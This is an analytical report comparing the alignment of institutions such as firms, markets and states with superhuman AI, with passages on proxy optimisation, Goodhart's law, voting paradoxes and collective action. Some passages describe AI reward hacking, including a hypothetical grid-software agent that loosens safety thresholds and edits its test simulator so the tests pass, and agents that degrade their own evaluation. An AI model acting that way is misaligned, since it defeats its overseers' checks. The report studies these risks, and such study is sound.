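# Do human institutions stay aligned with human values as they grow more capable, and what does that tell us about superhuman AI?

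## What it means for an institution to stay aligned

Companies, markets and states let people do things together that none of them could do alone, but they can also produce results that hardly any of those people would choose. This interests researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, because institutions are the closest thing we already have to a powerful artificial system meant to serve people. If institutions serve people worse as they grow more powerful, that may be a warning about AI systems far more capable than people, while the opposite trend may be a hopeful sign.

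A role-playing exercise from the 1970s shows the behaviour at issue. In *Social Irresponsibility in Management* (1977), J. Scott Armstrong had groups of students and managers play the board of Upjohn, a real drug company whose profitable product Panalba sometimes killed patients. Competitors sold equally good substitutes at the same price with almost no side effects. The boards had to decide whether to withdraw Panalba. None of the 57 groups did, and 79% chose to fight the regulator's ban. Armstrong also described the case in a questionnaire to 71 other people, of whom 97% called the decision to fight the ban irresponsible and only 2% said they would have made it as chairman.

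Acting as a group may not explain all of that gap. The questionnaire asked people to judge a decision Upjohn had already made, whereas the boards had to make one, and Armstrong's instructions made three of the seven board members favourable to Panalba from the start. But the real Upjohn did much the same as the role-played boards. It went to court against the regulator, applied political pressure, and kept selling Panalba abroad after the drug had to leave the American market in 1970. As an institution becomes more powerful, does its behaviour move closer to what people want from it or further away?

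### The terms of the question

A *collective* is a group of people, such as a company, a market or a state, whose joint behaviour can be described as pursuing results, whether or not the group has a mind. In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) applies the word "agent" to anything that perceives and acts, including humans, robots, corporations, nations and thermostats. Some groups fit the description better than others. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) starts from the intuition that a well-organised team counts as one agent and a random assortment of individuals does not. Markets are harder to classify. The coffee market supplies the world with coffee fairly reliably, though nobody in it sets out to do that.

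The *alignment* of a collective is the degree to which its results are what the people affected by it want. It matters that this definition covers everyone affected, because the pretend Upjohn boards did well by their shareholders and very badly by their customers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of alignment. Alignment is *explicit* when people steer an institution on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. It is *implicit* when the institution has to serve people because it cannot work without them. For example, a coffee drinker gets coffee because many farmers, hauliers and baristas work for pay, which they can then spend as consumers.

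*Capability*, or steering power, is how reliably a system can bring about the results it pursues, and across how wide a range of situations. This is close to what Russell calls power, the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others want or do. A firm that can design every part of a smartphone, and do it again next year with different staff, has more capability than any of its engineers.

Institutions mostly steer by a *proxy*, a measurable target such as profit or votes that stands in for what people want. Armstrong's invented accounts for the Panalba case show how much a proxy can differ from what it stands for. Of the board's five options, an immediate recall costs shareholders the most, 20 million dollars, but has the lowest total cost to shareholders, customers and employees, 22 million. Fighting the ban costs shareholders the least, 4 million, but has the highest total cost,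 38 million. The other three options follow the same pattern, so a board that ranks the options by shareholder losses puts them in exactly the reverse order of total losses.

Armstrong chose those figures to make an extreme case. A proxy can also drift in small steps, and *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from social media. A user wants meaningful connection, but the platform counts daily active users, its advertisers count ad impressions, and investors look at quarterly revenue.

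Economists use "agent" more narrowly than Russell does, to mean a party that acts on behalf of another, the *principal*. The standard example is a manager acting for shareholders. No contract between them can foresee everything, so a manager can follow the contract without serving its purpose. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) compares this to designing an AI system, where the reward the designer specifies will also leave things out.

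An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and is not reflected in its price. Armstrong's example is air pollution. The local community supplies a firm with clean air and gets dirty air back, which benefits the shareholders but harms the community. If managers answer only to shareholders, they have no duty to address the pollution until it threatens profits, for example through a boycott.

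This report compares institutions with a *superhuman optimiser*, an AI system that pursues goals much more effectively than any person or existing organisation. In 1997 the program Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, but it could only play chess. A superhuman optimiser would have a similar or much bigger advantage at running businesses, persuading voters or fighting wars.

### Level, slope and worst case

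People who ask whether institutions are aligned may be asking how aligned a collective is now (the *level*), whether its alignment rises or falls as it becomes more capable (the *slope*), or how bad its failures get (the *worst case*). On a graph of average alignment against capability, the level is the height of the curve at today's capability, and the slope is the direction in which the curve is heading. The curve doesn't show the worst case, which depends on how far below the average a bad decade or a bad government can fall.

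The modern state does well on level and terribly on worst case. In *The Handover*, a history of states and corporations, the Cambridge politics professor David Runciman (2023) credits them with a large part in the changes of the last two centuries, during which life expectancy more than doubled and education and leisure spread beyond the elite. The same institutions produced global wars and colonial exploitation, and they now have the means to kill everyone. A weak medieval kingdom would do poorly on level and well on worst case, because it did little for its subjects but could not have ended the world. Neither fact establishes the slope. Added capability increased both the good and the harm that states could do.

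For superhuman AI, the slope and the worst case matter more than the level. Such a system would be far to the right of every existing institution on the graph, so the height of the curve where companies and governments are today is little evidence of its height at that point. Even a well-measured slope would be only a partial guide, because the curve could bend.

The slope is the hardest of the three to measure. The ideal test would compare collectives that differ only in capability, but we have no historical examples of these. Russell notes that world output per head grew about tenfold between 1820 and 2010, and that this took factories, railways, steel, electricity, oil, computers and much else. States and companies became far more capable over the same period, partly because of those inventions and partly by organising and paying for them. Runciman lists rival explanations for the transformation,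 including the scientific revolution, capitalism, globalisation and luck, and rising welfare is compatible with all of them.

Welfare is also an unreliable measure of alignment because it can rise with capability alone. An institution that becomes ten times as capable while staying equally aligned will deliver much more of what people want. It could even become somewhat less aligned and still leave people better off. Two centuries of growth are therefore consistent with alignment rising, staying flat or falling gently as institutions become more capable.

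If drug companies today harm fewer patients than their predecessors did, the reason may be stronger regulators rather than any change inside the companies. Upjohn, for example, took Panalba off the American market because a regulator forced it to. Survival probably distorts the record as well. Kulveit and colleagues argue that past institutions depended on people and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs, so long-lived institutions are a favourable sample. Russell raises a problem that is harder to correct for, which is that culture and propaganda shape people's preferences to suit existing power structures. A government that persuaded its citizens to want less would look better aligned in any survey of their satisfaction.

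### Whose wants count

All of this assumes that there is such a thing as "what people want", but people disagree. Russell lists the difficulties for a machine whose actions affect more than one person, and they apply equally to a ministry. Some people have malicious preferences, and some mainly want to have more than their neighbours. There is no agreed way to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. Preferences also change with experience, so it is unclear whether to serve people's present preferences or the ones they will have in ten years. Work on AI has not settled the matter either. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticises alignment research for rarely trying to define values at all.

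Kulveit and colleagues define alignment as the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want, individually or collectively, and they explicitly do not argue that an aligned system is ethical or just. This definition is good for comparing institutions with AI because we can apply it to both without first settling moral philosophy. But it has uncomfortable results. Human trafficking serves its buyers, and it counts as badly misaligned only because its victims are also among the people affected. A society that did something cruel to a few people because nearly everyone wanted it would count as fairly well aligned.

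Edelman and colleagues object to measures of this kind on other grounds. Preferences inferred from behaviour mix up values with impulse, addiction and social pressure, so a compulsive scroller looks just like someone who scrolls because they enjoy the company. Preferences also leave out people's reasons, so on a pure preference measure, the move from accepting slavery to rejecting it looks like a change of taste, when most people would call it progress. They propose "thick" models of value, which record why a person holds a value and how it connects with other values. They concede that such models are still mostly theoretical. Researchers also cannot go back and collect them from people in the past, such as the Victorians.

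Armstrong's study offers a practical rule for now, which is to class an act as irresponsible if a vast majority of unbiased observers would agree that it was. The rule clearly covers selling a lethal drug when safe substitutes exist, but it can't settle questions on which unbiased observers disagree, such as the right rate of income tax. Because the rule picks out gross failures, evidence gathered under it will tend to show how badly institutions can behave more than how well they usually do.

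### From Hobbes to Runciman

People compared institutions to artificial beings long before computers existed. In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes described the state as an artificial man made by humans and out of humans, with magistrates for joints, reward and punishment for nerves, and laws for reason and will. He said its purpose was the safety of the people, which already implied that it could serve that purpose badly.

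Three centuries later, Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), extended the comparison to automatic machines in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1954). He feared devices that carry out an instruction literally, as the monkey's paw does in the old horror story, where a father wishes for a hundred pounds and receives it as compensation for his son's death at the factory. Wiener thought that bureaus, armies and corporations, which he called "machines of flesh and blood", carried the same danger, because an organisation that uses people as cogs and levers is still a machine.

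In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, which the reading guide *Superintelligence 5* summarizes. A *speed* superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A *quality* superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot. A *collective* superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects. Under Bostrom's definition, which the EA Forum reproduces, the whole must vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains, and no existing company or government does.

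Companies still resemble the collective form more than the other two. AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk to newcomers, points out that a corporation can do work far beyond any one person if the work divides into human-sized pieces. But no number of employees could write an operating system in a minute, and ten thousand average physicists would probably not have discovered general relativity, as Einstein did. Organisations are also often slower than their members. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from the retailer Target. An employee can step in at once, but the thinking behind the company's procedures and incentives took place months or years earlier.

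Russell pushes the comparison further than Bostrom did. In a Financial Times interview reprinted by the NZ Herald, he compared the fossil fuel industry to an AI system with the fixed objective of maximising profit, a machine with human components that had "outwitted the rest of the human race". Runciman treats states and corporations as the direct ancestors of AI. He argues that they brought about a "First Singularity", a transformation of human life as great as the one some futurists expect from thinking machines. He considers them machine-like because people can copy the design from place to place and it works with whoever is there. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reverses the comparison, suggesting that AI systems working together, for instance as a fully automated corporation, could form a group agent with aims distinct from those of its members.

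People draw two opposite lessons from this history, and they tend to look at different parts of it. The hopeful lesson is that the methods people have used with institutions may also work with AI, since people have lived for centuries alongside organisations much stronger than themselves and have on the whole benefited. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) proposes "institutional alignment" for a world of billions of AI agents, because the usual method of training a model on human feedback works like a parent correcting a child and cannot scale to that many agents. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) likewise treats safety as depending partly on the rules and incentives under which AI agents work together.

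The pessimistic reading is based on cases where institutions failed. In *The Alignment Problem Is Not New*, the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly (2023) argues that corporations, which the novelist Charlie Stross described as "slow AIs", are machines that people have already built and that pursue one number at everyone's expense. One of his examples is Purdue Pharma, which marketed the opioid OxyContin as non-addictive and lobbied regulators to limit the warnings to doctors. Part of the job of the people in charge of a company is to restrain it, but O'Reilly observes that companies pay them in stock options, which gives them the same target as the company.

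## Formal models: what happens when a proxy is pursued harder

O'Reilly worries that stock options tie managers more tightly to a single number. Goodhart's law is the standard warning against this. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed, while discussing monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised a shorter version in a 1997 article on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Funders of science, for example, would like to reward good scientists, but El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) point out in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that in practice people settle for the impact of a scientist's work, and then for the number of citations.

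The adage leaves open whether pursuing a spoiled measure is merely useless or does harm, and whether the trouble starts at once or only after the target has helped for a long time. Both questions matter for the slope, and both can be answered with mathematical models, though only for the simplified worlds those models describe.

### Paying for what can be measured

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of whatever the tests covered. One teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, went further in 1989 and gave her pupils the answers to a statewide test.

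In the model, an agent divides effort between several tasks, and the principal pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for whatever it can measure. Suppose a teacher has two tasks: basic skills, which tests measure, and higher-order thinking, which nothing measures. The best bonus for test scores is then the following quantity, scaled down to allow for noise in the scores and the teacher's dislike of risk:

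B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

Here B₁ and B₂ are how much the principal gains from a little more effort on basic skills and on thinking, respectively. C₁₂ is how much extra effort on one task raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the marginal cost of teaching thinking rises. If the two tasks compete for the teacher's time, C₁₂ is positive, and the value of the unmeasured task lowers the best bonus, which can fall to zero even when the test scores are perfectly accurate. If teaching one skill makes it easier to teach the other, C₁₂ is negative and the bonus should be larger.

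In Holmstrom and Milgrom's most extreme example, a builder remodels a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless without them. Any bonus for finishing on time makes the builder put all their effort into speed, so the owner does best to pay a flat fee. This works only if the builder is willing to do a fair amount of work, on whatever the owner asks, without a bonus.

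Firms often behave as though their managers knew this. Weak incentives are one way institutions already avoid pushing a proxy too hard. At the time of the article, managers of company-owned McDonald's and Burger King restaurants typically got no explicit bonus for sales or profit. Franchisees had a strong reason to sell more, because the companies took at most 10% of their sales. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that a franchisee also owns the restaurant's long-term value and so has a reason to protect it, whereas a manager with a sales bonus would let the restaurant run down.

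Wang and Huang (2026) apply the same model to AI in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. They prove that an agent will put less effort than is best for the principal into any aspect of quality that its evaluation misses. They also argue that the missed share grows as an agent gains tools, because tools can interact. If each tool and each pair of tools adds one aspect to check, ten tools produce 55 aspects and twenty produce 210. An evaluator who can check five aspects per tool covers 91% of them with ten tools and 48% with twenty. As a ministry adds departments, its auditors could miss a growing share of its work in the same way, although organisations often limit how much their departments depend on each other.

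These results describe a shortfall from the ideal, not a decline. In Wang and Huang's basic model, an agent with more effort to spend puts more into every aspect of quality, including the unmeasured ones, so the principal gains from the agent's extra capability even though it gets less than it could have. Extra capability can do harm only if the agent is able to use up something people already have.

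### A proxy that leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model exactly that in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). They describe the world by L numbers, one for each attribute people value. People's utility U is continuous and rises with every attribute. Resources are scarce, so a state s is feasible only if R(s) ≤ 0, where R also rises with every attribute. Each attribute k has a minimum value bₖ.

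The agent receives a proxy that covers only J of the L attributes. The proxy rises with every attribute it covers, so its only flaw is that it is incomplete. The agent then changes the world gradually, staying within the feasible states, until the proxy is as high as it can go.

*Theorem 1.* For any continuous, strictly increasing proxy on J < L attributes, if the state of the world settles at a final point z, then zₖ = bₖ for every attribute k that the proxy leaves out.

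Every attribute the proxy omits ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to raise something the proxy covers, so the agent would not have finished optimizing.

That isn't necessarily a disaster, since the floor might be tolerable. The second theorem gives the conditions under which the damage has no limit.

*Theorem 2.* The set of states with R(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact for every number u if and only if the following holds: for every u, every continuous, strictly increasing proxy on J < L attributes and every omitted attribute k, there is a number β such that, whenever bₖ < β, optimisation brings utility down to u or lower.

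"Compact" here means roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or intolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a form of diminishing returns is enough for this, provided the attributes contribute separately to utility and to resource use. As an attribute grows, the utility gained from each further unit of resources spent on it must shrink towards zero. The other condition, the low floor, is that at least one attribute the proxy omits can get very bad.

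The paper's example is a website that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). Utility is A + B + C + D, and because users' attention is finite, the squares of the four attributes can sum to at most 100. The designers can measure revenue easily and engagement with some difficulty, so the proxy is A + B. We can keep the arithmetic simple by assuming that no attribute falls below 0, that A equals B and that C equals D.

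| A and B (each) | C and D (each) | Proxy, A + B | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.78 | 4 | 17.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy and utility rise together until A = 5, after which utility falls while the proxy keeps rising. The last step is the most wasteful, adding about 0.14 to the proxy and cutting utility by about 1.9. Utility ends exactly where it would have been with no revenue or engagement. The loss stays modest because attributes can't fall below 0. Unlimited losses would require attributes that can fall far below 0, as when a community that has stopped being friendly becomes violent.

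Suppose a health ministry has targets for the number of operations and the length of waiting lists, but none for aftercare or nurses' morale. A weak ministry never gets past A = 5. It lacks the data and authority to make hospitals reorganise around the targets, so what it achieves is mostly good. A stronger ministry gets further along the curve, where queues get shorter but aftercare gets worse, and additional capability does more harm than good. An observer who had seen only the weak ministry improve would have no warning of this, because up to the peak the ministry's record looks just like that of a well-aligned institution.

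In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the agent moves along the curve over time. To read the table as a curve of capability, we have to assume that more capable institutions get further before anyone intervenes, which the theorems do not establish. Greater capability can also increase the available resources. If the squares could sum to 400 instead of 100, full optimisation of the same proxy would give a utility of 28.3, well above the previous maximum of 20. So a rich society whose institutions neglect half of what it values can be better off than a poor society whose institutions neglect nothing. This reasoning fails if the omitted attributes can fall low enough, because no amount of A and B then makes up for the losses.

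AI developers see a similar rise and fall in practice. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a high score early in training goes with real quality. Strong optimisation then pushes a model towards kinds of output that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where superficial features dominate the score.

### How much a safe objective has to contain

Designers might respond by adding the missing attributes to the proxy. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) estimate how much information this would require. Their agent understands its environment very well and maximises a fixed objective that scores outcomes. They count a result as catastrophic if it is much worse for people than what they would get from an agent that knew nothing about the world or their wishes. They prove that avoiding catastrophe takes at least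 D/p bits of information about what people want, where D grows as safe outcomes become rarer and p is the highest chance that any particular outcome is achievable. If p is one in a million, the designer has to supply at least a million times D bits, because most of the safe outcomes on any list will be unachievable and the agent needs alternatives.

The proof assumes that the agent can't use what it learns about the value of one outcome to judge any other, which makes specification look harder than it is. Marklund and colleagues relax this by letting the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, and argue that the number would still be prohibitive. They illustrate the danger with an AI agent that maintains an electricity grid's software and is scored on having few outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety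 thresholds, and it edits the simulator so that the tests still pass.

An incompetent agent is safe in this model. If it took random actions, for example, it could not get its changes to the grid software accepted. Marklund and colleagues also prove what they call Goldilocks' Law: however few bits of information the designer can supply, some proxy combined with a limited amount of optimisation does better than an uninformed agent. This would explain how a company can do a lot of good with a target as crude as profit, as long as it is only moderately good at maximising profit.

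The theorem covers only objectives defined over outcomes, however, and much of the law restricts actions regardless of their outcomes. A firm may not bribe an official, however much profit or public benefit would follow. Such rules block many of the strategies that a pure maximiser would find, so an institution under the rule of law is safer than the agent in the model, though how much safer depends on the loopholes. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) compare setting goals for an AI to writing laws without loopholes, and note that people work hard to satisfy the letter of a law when they benefit from it. They expect greater capability to magnify even small ambiguities.

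### When the gap has a heavy tail

El-Mhamdi and Hoang write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is the gap between the two. Optimising means keeping only the options with the highest M, and they ask whether M and G are still correlated among those options. A *weak* Goodhart's law holds if the correlation fades to zero, making more selection useless, and a *strong* one holds if it turns negative, making more selection harmful.

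The answer depends on the tail of the gap, meaning how often the gap takes extreme values. An education ministry might rank schools by exam results and expand the top few. If the gap has a thin tail, as in the bell curve, a school needs both good teaching and some luck to reach the top. If the tail is heavy, a few gaps are enormous and determine which schools come first. Wholesale cheating, as happened in Greenville, would produce gaps like that. The highest-ranked schools would then be mostly cheats, and expanding the top 1% would give worse results than expanding the top 20%.

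El-Mhamdi and Hoang work this out for several distributions, mostly assuming that the gap is independent of the goal. In the weak case, the goal has an upper limit and the gap follows an exponential distribution, and the average true value of the selected options rises and then levels off. In the strong case, the gap follows a power law, which has a much heavier tail, and the average rises and then falls back to that of options picked at random. Even then, people are no worse off than if they had never selected. When both the goal and the gap follow power laws, the result depends on which has the heavier tail. The measure keeps improving at the top if the goal does, but the correlation turns negative if the gap does.

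A high overall correlation between a measure and the goal gives little protection against backfiring. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rule of thumb for cases where the gap between the two is heavy-tailed. Under this rule, a measure that correlates 0.9 with the goal can backfire if people use it to keep less than about half of the options. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

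They also simulated recommendation algorithms for a user who becomes hooked on past content, using a measure that underestimated how hooked the user became. The measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal. Out of 100,000 candidate algorithms, the one that scored highest on the measure scored 986 on the true goal, while the highest score any candidate achieved on that goal was 56,539.

Pursuing a proxy harder can cause unlimited true losses when the gap between the proxy and the goal depends on how well an option meets the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where this gap has the heaviest tails for the worst options, so the strongest selection on the proxy picks the very worst of them. It is as if the worst-run banks were also the most likely to fake their accounts on a huge scale.

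Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study such dependence further. If goal and gap both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the gap, the correlation at the top still fades to zero, but the goal keeps rising without limit. They call this the *benign* case. If the gap is independent of the goal and has a quarter of its variance, about 80% of each further point on the measure is real improvement. In a second example, the goal has a thin tail, the gap has a heavy one, and large gaps tend to come with low values of the goal. Selection then drives the goal down to its minimum, and does so faster if the gap's tail is somewhat lighter. Heavier tails are therefore not always worse when goal and gap are linked.

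*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) draws on these results to call for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI systems. It argues that nobody can write down the true goal of such a system, so nobody can measure the tail of the gap or locate the breaking point in advance. It also treats the strong case as a plausible default. The argument that the breaking point is unknowable is convincing. The claim about the default is less convincing, because the theorems cover only a handful of distributions and the benign case is one of them. People can at least look back at an institution's audits and scandals to see how bad the gap has been. But the worst cases so far may be a poor guide to a more capable institution, which can reach options that nobody has tried.

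### Can people update the proxy fast enough?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems assume that the proxy is fixed and that the agent never stops and has no concern of its own for what people want. Institutions differ on all three counts. Their staff have consciences and stop work at the end of the day. Wang and Huang allow for something like a conscience by using a number between 0 and 1 for how far an agent follows its evaluation rather than its principal's real aims. An observer can estimate this number by comparing how the agent behaves with and without evaluation. Most importantly, people revise the proxies, as when governments rewrite laws, voters replace governments and boards change bonus schemes.

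Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that revising the proxy can help a lot but guarantees nothing against the worst possible agent. Such an agent might destroy a huge amount of something the proxy omits for a tiny gain in the proxy, so the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. They therefore assume an efficient agent, which sacrifices an omitted attribute only as far as the proxy gains from it. This assumption is generous to institutions. In Armstrong's Panalba accounts, for example, fighting the ban instead of recalling the drug costs other people twice what it saves shareholders.

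With an efficient agent, people should put into the proxy whichever attributes would currently add the most utility per unit of resources. By Theorem 3, any gain in this proxy also raises utility within some neighbourhood of the current state. When the agent reaches the edge of that neighbourhood, people choose the attributes again. In the website example, the right attributes are always the scarcest. The designers would start with A + B, switch to C + D if A and B went past 5, and stop at the peak of 20.

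This works only if the agent stays inside the neighbourhood between updates, so its speed multiplied by the time between updates must be small enough. An agent that moves ten times as fast needs updates ten times as often. Suppose voters can change an agency's target every four years, and the agency starts at A = 4, where utility is 19.7. If A rises by 0.2 a year, utility is almost exactly 20 at the next election, but if A rises by 0.75 a year, utility is 16. Voters could then change the target and undo the damage, if it is reversible.

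Real laws and elections are fast enough in some cases but not in others. Prices and sales figures reach companies every day, but they cover only what buyers notice and pay for. Elections cover more but are much cruder. A choice between four parties conveys at most two bits of information about what the country wants, however carefully the voters thought about it. The theorem also assumes that people can see every attribute and know which ones they care about most. Voters may take years to notice that aftercare has got worse, and a parliament may take several more to respond.

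Slow updating did less damage when institutions also changed slowly. A company that needed a decade to reorganise around a new target gave regulators most of a decade to notice. If institutions speed up and legislatures don't, a four-year cycle that once kept an agency near the peak will let the agency go far past it.

A more capable agent may also slow people's efforts to update the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell stress that the agent must not hinder people from changing it. Wang and Huang conjecture that above some threshold of capability, an agent goes from gaming its evaluation to degrading the evaluation itself, though they have only partly analyzed this so far. Purdue's lobbying over OxyContin similarly targeted the people whose job was to correct the company.

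## Formal models: group decisions, competition and rulers who need their people

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's agent consistently pursues a single objective, but real institutions have to combine the views of many people. Models of voting and competition show that an institution may not be sensible or public-spirited even if the people in it are. Models of markets and rulers show that selfish people can serve others well when they need something from them.

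### A board that contradicts itself

Suppose a board of three will launch a product only if it is both safe and useful. All three members accept this rule and apply it correctly.

| | Safe? | Useful? | Launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Chloe | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Suppose a board has a rule to launch a product if it is safe and useful. A majority may judge the product safe, and a majority may judge it useful, while a majority also opposes launching it. The board will then launch if it votes separately on safety and usefulness and follows its rule, but not if it votes directly on launching. Legal scholars first noticed this problem in courts with several judges. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call the general version the discursive dilemma.

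With three conditions, a group can even choose something that every member opposes. In another of List and Pettit's examples, the employees who own a company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They will do so only if the danger is serious, the guard works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each of three employees rejects a different condition, and so opposes the purchase, but accepts the other two. Every condition therefore has majority support, and a group that decides by its majority view on each condition will give up the pay rise.

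Other procedures share this problem with majority voting. List and Pettit ask for group judgments that are complete (they settle every question), consistent, and deductively closed (the group accepts whatever follows from what it already accepts). They prove that no procedure can guarantee this while meeting three conditions. *Universal domain* requires the procedure to work for any combination of rational views members might hold. *Anonymity* requires it to give every member's views equal weight. *Systematicity* requires the procedure to treat all propositions alike, so that two propositions with the same supporters get the same answer.

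Systematicity is the easiest condition to reject. A board has no obvious reason to decide about launching the same way it decides about safety, and it could vote on the premises and let the conclusion follow. List and Pettit accept that this works, but members must first agree on which questions are the premises, and most of them may still reject the conclusion. The board could instead let its chair settle any contradictions, but this would give up anonymity. It could also require a supermajority. With k questions, a threshold of more than (k − 1)/k of the votes rules out contradictions. For the three questions about the product, that is more than two-thirds, so a board of three would have to be unanimous and would often decide nothing.

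These remedies matter for alignment because an institution needs consistent judgments to pursue its goals reliably. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it must decide whether to cut other spending, and a majority may well oppose that. To carry out its programme, the party needs someone with the authority to overrule one of these majorities. Company directors have such authority, subject to a possible revolt by shareholders. An institution can therefore become less responsive as it becomes more capable, even when everyone in it means well. The theorem does not show that this loss is large, however. If members' views line up from left to right and their number is odd, majority voting gives the judgments of the member in the middle.

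### Arrow's theorem

Preferences are also hard to combine. Suppose three councillors rank a road, a school and a clinic as follows:

1. road, school, clinic
2. school, clinic, road
3. clinic, road, school

Two of the three councillors prefer the road to the school, two prefer the school to the clinic, and two prefer the clinic to the road. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785. It gives whoever sets the order of the votes a lot of power. A chair who wants the clinic can put the road against the school, which the road wins, and then put the road against the clinic. With a different order, the same councillors would choose the road or the school.

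The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble goes well beyond this way of voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out the result in its modern form. If there are more than two options, no procedure for turning individual rankings into a group ranking meets all five of these conditions:

- *Unrestricted domain:* it works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
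- *Social ordering:* it always produces a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
- *Weak Pareto:* if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group ranking.
- *Non-dictatorship:* there is no person whose strict preferences the group ranking always follows.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives:* how the group ranks two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.

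Some political scientists, following William Riker, go too far in concluding that the "will of the people" is an illusion. A procedure that fails for some conceivable set of preferences may work for the ones people actually have. For example, if voters judge budgets by size, and each likes a budget less the further it is from their favourite, majority voting among an odd number of voters produces no cycles and the median voter's favourite wins. Arrow's theorem also covers only procedures that use rankings alone. Methods in which voters grade the options can escape it, although they need a grade to mean much the same thing whoever gives it.

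Arrow's theorem limits how well institutions can be aligned, but it has no bearing on whether alignment changes as they grow more capable. When majority preferences form a cycle, a majority will prefer some alternative to whatever the institution does, whether it is a village council or a superpower. The theorem also doesn't explain why an institution would do something that nearly everyone opposes. Majority voting and many other methods never rank an option above one that everyone prefers to it.

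### Restraint that nobody can afford alone

People may agree completely about what they want and still fail to get it. Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, considers a society of a million people that would benefit from a public good, such as peace and order. A typical person receives about a millionth of the gain but bears the whole cost of contributing. If someone's contribution costs them 100 and brings society a benefit of a million, they get back 1 and lose 99. In a band of a few families, each family's share of the benefit is large enough to make contributing worthwhile.

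The same logic protects bad institutions from the people they harm. Olson calls it a mistake to assume that subjects will overthrow an autocrat just because they would be better off without one. Anyone who rebels takes a personal risk for benefits that go to everyone. This weakens explicit alignment in general, since complaining to a regulator or reading a party's manifesto also takes one person's time for the benefit of millions.

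A race has a similar structure, but with few parties and more pressure on each. Suppose two companies are developing competing drugs, and each can spend another year on safety tests or skip them. The first number in each cell is company A's payoff and the second is company B's.

| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A skips | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each company gains 1 by skipping the tests, whatever the other does. Both therefore skip them and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both tested. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Appointing more conscientious managers helps only if they are willing to lose to a less conscientious rival, and a company that keeps losing may not survive.

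Yet people often cooperate without anyone forcing them. In *Introduction to ‘The Possibility of Cooperation’*, the political theorist Michael Taylor attacks the common argument that people need a state to further their shared interests. Repeated dealings can make cooperation worthwhile. If the two companies expect to meet again, each can keep testing for as long as the other does. A company that skips the tests then gains 1 extra today but loses 2 in every later round, so testing is worthwhile as long as the chance of another round is at least one in three.

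Olson accepts this for small groups, whose members notice what the others do and can respond. In a society of a million, hardly anyone notices if one more person stops contributing. Repetition also fails when a company expects the winner of the current round to take the whole market for good, because it then expects no later rounds in which it could lose anything.

### When competition serves people

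The rivalry that makes companies skip tests also stops them from overcharging. Economists express the benefits of competition in the first welfare theorem, which Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved in its modern form in 1951. Under this theorem, a competitive market in equilibrium is Pareto efficient, meaning that nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off. The theorem assumes that there are no externalities, that no buyer or seller is big enough to influence prices, that everyone knows what they are buying, and that there is a market for everything people care about.

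To prove this, suppose another distribution of goods made one person better off and nobody worse off. At market prices, that person's new goods must cost more than they can afford, or they would have bought them already. Everyone else's new goods must cost at least as much as what they buy now. The new distribution would therefore cost more in total than the economy earns, and firms that already maximise profits cannot produce goods worth that much.

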